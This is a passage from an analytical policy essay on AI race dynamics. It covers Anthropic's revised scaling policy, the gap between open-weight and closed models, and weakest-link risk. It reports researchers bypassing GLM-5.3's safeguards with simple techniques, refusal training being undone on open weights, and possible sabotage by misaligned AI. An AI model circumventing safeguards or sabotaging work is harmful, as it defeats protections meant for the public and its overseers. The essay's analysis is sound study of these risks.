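Plan A's supporters reply that change would still be very fast under their slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes a future under the plan in which the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. This future is imagined, so the figures show what its writers expect, not what a treaty would achieve. But they also show that someone can support an agreement without wanting AI progress to stop.

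This reply is less useful to supporters of a complete halt. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models and develop new ones for specific purposes such as drug discovery. But Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI during the halt, which could last decades. They think the halt is worth this loss because it would only postpone the benefits, while extinction would end them permanently. People who consider extinction very unlikely will not think the halt is worth it.

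### Abuse of a global authority

An authority that can track chips, approve training runs and interview researchers could use those powers to control people as well as AI. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse. They expect that, without an agreement, a private company will build superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with a government, and that one to ten people will control it. To reduce the danger of abuse, they propose defining the authority's powers narrowly, making its work more open and having several countries oversee it.

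At first, though, the "several countries" would be just the United States and China. They could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, and every other member would have to accept the change or leave. The draft forbids members to use an attack on a data centre as an excuse for seizing territory or changing a government. But the Executive Council would judge whether an attack was justified, and since it acts by consensus, either country could probably block a finding against itself. A smaller country that gave up its own AI ambitions would have little protection if the two governments misused their power. Adding members to the Council would protect smaller countries better, but it would also let more governments veto urgent decisions.

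## Whether caution costs a developer its place in the race

People who would rely on companies and people who want laws or treaties disagree first about how much a developer loses by being careful. If it loses little, it can test thoroughly and hold back a model it has doubts about, whatever its rivals do. But if being careful means losing its place at the front, even a developer that takes the danger seriously has a reason to hurry, and someone outside the company has to change its incentives.

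### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave this question a mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. The model has five parts:

- *Capability* (c) is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from the range 0 to µ.
- *Safety level* (s) is the team's own choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
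- The *score* is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- *Disaster risk* is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' carelessness does no harm.
- *Enmity* (e) is how much a team minds losing to another. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

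The number µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins, and teams gain little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, skimping decides the race, and every team ends up taking almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Suppose n teams all choose the same s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the disaster risk in the races it would have won anyway. Those are one in n, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

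s = µ/(en).

Every team chooses complete safety if µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, is at least as large as the number of teams (n) multiplied by their enmity (e), which is how much each team dislikes a rival winning. Adding teams lowers the level of safety they choose (s), because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

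The formulas for all three cases that Armstrong and colleagues consider give these disaster risks when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects and building trust between them. But they found that extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

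More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak drops precautions to catch up. When all the capabilities are public, the leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is. If its lead over the second team is Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

A later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), changes this result by allowing the team with the lower score some chance of winning. They find that public information makes teams race harder when they discover they are close, but less hard when they discover they are far apart. The second effect can be larger, in which case publishing capabilities makes a disaster less likely. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when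 a small lead makes victory much more likely.

Both models assume that safety slows a team down. In the score c − s, each unit of precaution cancels a unit of progress, which supporters of company responsibility would dispute. If careful developers attract better staff, or if customers prefer reliable products, some precautions raise the score. The 2013 model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that each team chooses its safety level only once. In a market where the second-best product still sells, teams would lose less by finishing second and would have less reason to take risks.

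### When care pays whatever the rival does

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how the same precaution can need outside rules in one case but not another. Two firms compete for a prize of 100. If both take care, each wins half the time and the risk of a disaster is 2%. If one firm takes less care, it wins 80% of the time and the risk rises to 10%. If both take less care, each wins half the time again, but the risk is 20%.

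A disaster also costs each firm something, whichever of them caused it. A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the disaster risk times this private loss. The table gives the payoff to the first firm for a private loss of 100 and a private loss of 500:

| First firm | Second firm | First firm wins | Disaster risk | Payoff if the loss is 100 | Payoff if the loss is 500 |
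|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes care | takes care | 50% | 2% | 48 | 40 |
| cuts care | takes care | 80% | 10% | 70 | 30 |
| takes care | cuts care | 20% | 10% | 10 | −30 |
| cuts care | cuts care | 50% | 20% | 30 | −50 |

With a loss of 100, each firm does better by cutting care whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 48 if the rival is careful, and 30 instead of 10 if the rival cuts care. Both therefore cut care and get 30 each, although they would have got 48 each if both had been careful. Neither can fix this alone, so they need a rule that binds them both. With a loss of 500, each firm does better by taking care, getting 40 instead of 30 if the rival is careful and −30 instead of −50 if the rival cuts care. Both are then careful without a rule, even though the technology and the danger are the same.

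A firm that cuts care gains 30 in expected prize money but raises the risk of disaster by 8 percentage points if its rival is careful and by 10 if its rival isn't. It breaks even if its own loss from a disaster would be 375 in the first case and 300 in the second. If that loss is between 300 and 375, each firm does best by choosing the opposite of what its rival does, so one firm is careful and the other takes advantage of it.

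A government can therefore make firms more careful by raising their private loss, for example through liability, as long as the firms have the money to pay. Cheaper safeguards also help. If cutting care won only 55% of races, it would bring in an extra 5 instead of 30, and a firm would do better by being careful even if its private loss were only 100. A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If the prize were 200, the private loss would have to exceed 750 before being careful was always the better choice. The real prize is very large. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

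Outsiders might reasonably want much stricter precautions than even careful firms would choose. In the example, a 2% risk remains when both firms take care. If a disaster would cost the rest of the world 10,000, that risk has an expected cost of 200, twice the value of the prize.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an attempt to be careful without waiting for rivals. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to adopt a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such advanced models would require.

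Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause training or deployment.

The promise to pause had an exception, though, which Williams and Freund traced through the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate, if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the promise already depended on what rivals did, but Anthropic put the exception in a footnote.

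Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The main safeguards are *classifiers*, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, ways to get around the safeguards, and has stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. When it announced the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to do all this alone and "at reasonable costs". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a policy of this kind, because the work needed help from many busy departments.

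The standard that Anthropic met was narrower than it had been a few weeks earlier. Version 2.2, which took effect the same month, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes ASL-3 weaker evidence of how much caution a developer can take on alone without falling behind.

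### Three reasons for changing the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and gave three reasons:

1. *The evidence was unclear.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. With evidence like this, Anthropic could not make a strong case to other companies and governments for acting too.
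2. *Governments had moved slowly.* Policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and proposals for safety rules had made little progress at the federal level.
3. *The higher safety levels were too demanding for one company.* Anthropic quoted a report from RAND, a research organisation, which said that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

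The third reason applies when nobody can yet build a safeguard, so a company has to choose between waiting and going ahead without it. Rivals are a secondary factor, but they matter because they can overtake a company that waits. Anthropic could have avoided the choice by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet easily, but it wrote that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

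Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

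### What Anthropic will do alone and what it asks of everyone

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does so at four thresholds, which version 3.4 describes roughly as follows:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| *Known weapons:* AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams have not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
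| *New weapons:* AI can replace the few experts able to develop novel ones | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument about well-funded groups, probably with security at about RAND's level 4, which is meant to resist theft by states |
| *Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:* AI has enough access to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the overall risk | Argue strongly that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
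| *Automated research:* AI can replace the research staff or doubles the pace of AI progress | Try ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment, improve the search for jailbreaks and publish the results | Argue strongly that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

For known weapons and misaligned AI, Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation by itself, though it gives no guarantee. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research, the two thresholds at which the recommendations call for security that could stop a state.

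Security works without an agreement, but an agreement could reduce the money and time a company needs to be secure enough. Anthropic writes that developers and states under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. A company would then need to defend itself only against those outside the regime.

Two new kinds of document support the plan. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals that Anthropic intends to meet but has not bound itself to. *Risk Reports*, issued every three to six months, explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models would pose a similar danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If this argument is a major part of the decision, the report must be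 approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The April revisions changed the research threshold and gave the trust the power to demand an outside review. The May revision redefined the threshold for new weapons. Version 3.4, from July, changed the research threshold again and is still current, according to Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026.

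### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4 promises more in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
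| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make this argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment resembles the leader's choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a long lead lets the leader be cautious. The second removes the fear of losing to a less careful rival. But neither applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to be less careful. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. It also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which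 situation it is in.

These commitments soon became relevant. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the automated research threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

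One way to meet the threshold is to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two used to. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which better algorithms and more computing power are together equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, the increase would be 81-fold. AI doing research must also plausibly account for a large part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

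Even experts with access to Anthropic's private data could not be sure when it crossed this line. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, the testing organisation METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic thought they probably hadn't. An if-then promise is difficult to enforce when the measurement is this close to the threshold.

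Outsiders know even less about the November decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so competition makes it harder for the public to check a decision about safety.

The appendix does not seem to have required a delay after the threshold was met. Anthropic's competitors were probably too close for the first commitment to apply, and there was no strong public evidence that all of them could show their models were safe. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced later that month was a separate, voluntary decision.

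### Whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise

Critics charge that Anthropic made a binding promise and dropped it just before it would have constrained the company. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let its promise to pause seem firmer than it was, and that some people have lost trust in its other commitments as a result. The dates support the critics, since Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 and announced in November that it had met the research threshold. Under the old policy, dramatic acceleration of this kind would have called for safeguards that Anthropic feared it could not provide alone.

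Distrust has spread beyond the dispute over the policy. The day before Anthropic sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the center, counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding, but he defends the change. He argues that the old policy made it harder to assess risk honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure before the decisions became harder.

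Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would have achieved much. Some competitors close behind would have treated it as an opportunity, and without clear evidence of danger, the public might have dismissed it as alarmism. He rejects the view that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies would rather race than have everyone hold back. If he is right, assurances from competitors would not be enough, and a government would have to compel the companies that do not want to slow down.

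Karnofsky hopes that ambitious but achievable goals will motivate staff more than impossible ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* provides some early support for this. The company aimed to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that at least matched the combined efforts of its paid outside testers. It finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic set this goal and judged its own success, so the result is weak evidence about goals that would seriously slow it down.

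Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic could have left the promise in place and paused, left it in place and later used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

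Williams and Freund still worry that other companies, which had copied Anthropic's policy, may now weaken theirs without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. They also say that Anthropic still grades most of its own work, and that it could have made more promises that would have burdened it little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models. If collective action is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In essays later that year, Amodei partly did so by asking for legal limits on the speed of development.

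Another change they point out may matter more than the lost promise. The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors were careless. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic often can't tell how careful its competitors are, so the starting point will often decide what it does, and that now favours going ahead over caution.

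### What a careful developer has lost so far

Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he gave the example of the Mythos model, which the company had held back for four months. The delay did not ruin Anthropic, which completed the largest initial public offering ever in November 2026.

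This evidence is about delayed releases, though, and a company can keep doing research while it waits to sell a model. A long pause in training would set a developer back further, and no leading developer has tried one yet. Nobody can know how much further ahead Anthropic would be if it had released Mythos immediately.

A developer that loses the lead may also keep more influence than Anthropic's argument suggests. Amodei concedes in his November essay that a company that isn't first can still encourage its rivals to copy good practices, although he thinks this works less well. Mowshowitz replies that staying in front also makes rivals race harder. He does not think the better practices are worth the extra speed, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

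Whether a careful developer should cut corners to keep up with a careless one also depends on where the danger comes from. In the two-firm example, each firm's carelessness adds to the risk, which is 10% if one firm cuts corners and 20% if both do. The careful firm therefore makes everyone safer by staying careful, even though it will probably lose the race.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions count. If a careless team with a safety level of 0.2 is about to win, the risk of disaster is 80%. A more careful team that could overtake it by lowering its own safety level from 1 to 0.6 would reduce the risk to 40%. Anthropic's case for keeping up is strongest for dangers that depend only on the winner's precautions, such as losing control of the first superintelligence. It is much weaker for accidents like the break-ins of 2026, which any developer can cause,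 whether or not it is winning.

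## Whether one careless developer undoes the care of the others

If any developer can cause a disaster, the danger to the world depends on all of them together. Suppose developer *i* causes one with probability pᵢ. Suppose also that the developers are independent, meaning that one developer's disaster makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if every developer avoids a disaster, so we multiply those chances together and subtract the result from one:

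total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With invented numbers for three developers, this gives:

| | First | Second | Third | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A careful developer reaches zero | 0% | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| The careless developer matches the others | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |

Making one careful developer perfectly safe would lower the total risk by less than a point, while ordinary care at the careless one would lower it by almost nine. The careless developer matters most because it has the most risk left to remove. The developers' efforts nearly add up, since each percentage point of risk removed lowers the total by 0.89 points at a careful developer and by 0.98 at the careless one. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the careful developer's improvement would not lower the total at all. But if the careless developer were 95% likely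 to cause a disaster, removing a careful developer's last point of risk would lower the total by only 0.05 points.

The total risk also grows with the number of developers. Twenty developers with a risk of 1% each produce a total risk of 18.2%, which is higher than the total for the three developers at the start. In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, Brundage worries that too few safety and security specialists are spread over a growing number of companies and products. Merging some projects would let these specialists concentrate on fewer systems, but he notes that it could also weaken competition or speed up AI enough to cancel the benefit. He also raises the milder option of making companies share more of what they learn about safety.

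### What the formula leaves out

Developers' risks are linked because they use similar training methods, so a flaw that nobody has noticed could cause disasters at several of them at once. In the extreme case, the careful developers would have disasters only when the careless one did too. The total risk would then be 10%, the same as the careless developer's own, and the others could not lower it by being more careful. For given individual risks, shared flaws therefore make the total risk lower but more dependent on the worst developer.

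Developers also change one another's risks, which can rise when they race and fall when they publish safety methods. A leader's advances may give followers something to copy, but its tools may also help other people defend themselves against what the followers release. The dispute about misuse is mostly about these two effects. The formula also treats every disaster as equally bad, although a small accident at one company might frighten the rest into taking more care.

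### Misuse and the least guarded model

Someone refused by one chatbot can turn to an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. If that model is equally capable and has no safeguards, the refusal protects little. But it still protects against anything the open-weight model can't do, so we need to know how far behind open-weight models are.

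Several groups have measured how far open-weight models are behind the most capable models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from a cybersecurity version of this index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

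| Estimate | Period | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | early 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | general | 93 days |

The 93-day gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow between releases, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka points out that companies may also have had equally good private models earlier. That would give those companies more warning, but it would help other defenders only if the companies shared the models or what they had learned from them.

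### How well safeguards on open-weight models hold

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. It can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that even an unaltered model can refuse some dangerous requests but not others. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gave this Chinese open-weight model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese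 ones. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on the danger because it did not test versions with the safeguards removed.

Z.ai, the company behind the model, took more care with the next version. It delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added safeguards to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though critics doubted that these would last after the release. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques always failed against protected versions of Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor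 of Z.ai, but their finding fits what the two governments' testers found with other open-weight models.

Developers may do better by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several small models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen. But the models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. The approach is also harder to apply to hacking, which requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

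Attackers already seem to be using open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a freely available hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If those reports are right, refusals by Claude or ChatGPT could not have prevented the attack.

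### Why customers do not force the laggards to improve

The House committee described the Korean attack in a November 2026 report, which it wrote with the House's select committee on China after a seven-month investigation. The committees found that American businesses of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought it might need six months to replace one of them.

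The two Republican chairmen compared this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Their main worries are dependence on China and hidden flaws in the models, which are different from misuse. A model that summarises complaints on an American server doesn't help anyone attack a bank, and the committees accept that running it in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

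But the findings weaken the argument that market pressure will make careless developers improve. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so they could not punish a developer by withdrawing payment. They also had little commercial reason to care whether a model refuses to help hackers.

The chairmen want the United States to build competitive open-weight models of its own. That would reduce dependence on China, but people could remove the safeguards from an equally capable American model too. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban would not have recalled copies people had already downloaded or stopped Chinese developers from publishing more.

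### How much the leaders help the laggards

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If the accusation is right, the six companies trained their models on the outputs of American companies' models, against those companies' wishes. A distilled model may pick up much of the original's ability without its screening and monitoring.

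Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. The American complaint is partly about how the companies got the data. The House committees write that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

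People also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A White House memorandum in April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking abilities of an earlier model from Z.ai. But British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall.

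A careful leader can lengthen its lead by detecting false accounts used for distillation, and companies can do more by sharing what they detect, but these measures will gain much less time if distillation isn't the main reason followers keep up. Training also keeps getting cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with any given ability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. A model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $100,000 five years later, and many more organisations could build one without copying anyone.

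### What a leader can do with a head start

The opposing case rests on what a careful developer can do in the months before a dangerous ability spreads. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits by itself. It limited access to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

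A less careful developer did follow, but Anthropic's caution still made a difference. If the company had published Mythos Preview without safeguards, attackers and defenders would have received the same tool on the same day. GLM-5.3 was also slightly weaker than Mythos Preview in October, scoring 160 to its 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and the best closed models had reached 171 by then.

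But a defender has to fix a flaw as well as find it, and the fix has to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users' computers. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built attacks that worked against six recent versions of the browser. Publishing a fix before delivering it can therefore help attackers, although software makers can reduce this danger by shortening the delay.

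In general, a head start helps if defenders need less time than the ability takes to spread. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years. Vaccines are also slow. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to its first authorisation, and CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even that would be longer than the 93-day gap in general ability. The gap for biology may be different, and AISI warns that its cyber results don't extend to other abilities.

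Defenders can also benefit when a dangerous ability spreads. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have powerful defensive tools, instead of depending on access that a few companies control. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. A small team outside Project Glasswing might be safer with GLM-5.3 than with no comparable model, even though attackers have it too.

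### Resilience instead of containment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against worrying mainly about the least careful developer in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to put *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, ahead of preventing AI from spreading. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost is falling, so keeping powerful models in a few hands would require increasingly intrusive controls.
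2. Those few hands would be a weakness too. If most of society relied on a handful of models, a flaw in one could harm everybody who used it.
3. A model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A fraudulent email and an honest sales email may use the same words, and the difference lies in what the sender does next.
4. Defences therefore work better where the harm would occur, such as in email filters and browsers, and they work whichever model the attacker used.

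They also argue that automation has helped defenders before. Software makers use tools to search for flaws in their own programs, and they fix many of these flaws before an attacker finds them.

If this is right, one careless developer cannot undo everybody else's care, because much of society's protection never depended on developers. The Korean banks could have had better defences without an agreement with DeepSeek. But resilience takes money and time to build, and the banks evidently were not resilient enough. The argument is weakest for harms people can't recover from. Scher and colleagues' objection about cheap biological attacks applies here, since a society that is good at rebuilding after a cyberattack may still be unable to stop an epidemic. Caution by the leading developers also helps resilience, because a longer head start gives society more time to build its defences.

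### Where the weakest link governs

The answer differs by type of harm, and in most cases a measurement could help settle it:

| Harm | Whose care matters most | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty product harms its own users | each developer's, for its own product | failure rates for each model in ordinary use |
| An AI agent breaks into outsiders' systems by accident | everyone's, in proportion to the risk each adds | serious incidents for each developer, compared with how much people use its agents |
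| Criminals use AI to attack software | the leader's while its head start lasts, then the least careful capable developer's | the share of known flaws that users' computers still have when an open model can exploit them |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | the least careful capable developer's | how much the best open model improves novices' results in safe laboratory trials, and how quickly countermeasures can reach people |

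It is less clear whether one careless developer could cause a loss of control despite the others' precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the precautions of the first developer to build superintelligence matter. That would be true if the first superintelligence were safe and could stop any dangerous system that a careless developer built later. But if attacking is much easier than defending, a weaker system might still cause a catastrophe, and the outcome would depend on the least careful developer.

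Researchers could study a small version of this question now by having a strong, closely supervised model defend a simulated network against a weaker, unrestricted one. They could then vary the difference in ability to see how large a lead the defender needs. The simulated networks behind AISI's July results could not answer this question because they had no active defenders.

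## How much time each level of action can buy

Pacing is the one safety component whose whole purpose is to gain time, so we can ask how many months each level of governance could gain. Three quantities determine what a slowdown is worth:

- the *delay* (d), or how much later the developers that slow down will reach a dangerous level of ability;
- the *lead* (L), or how far ahead they are of the nearest developer that carries on as before;
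- the *need* (T), or how much extra time safety researchers require.

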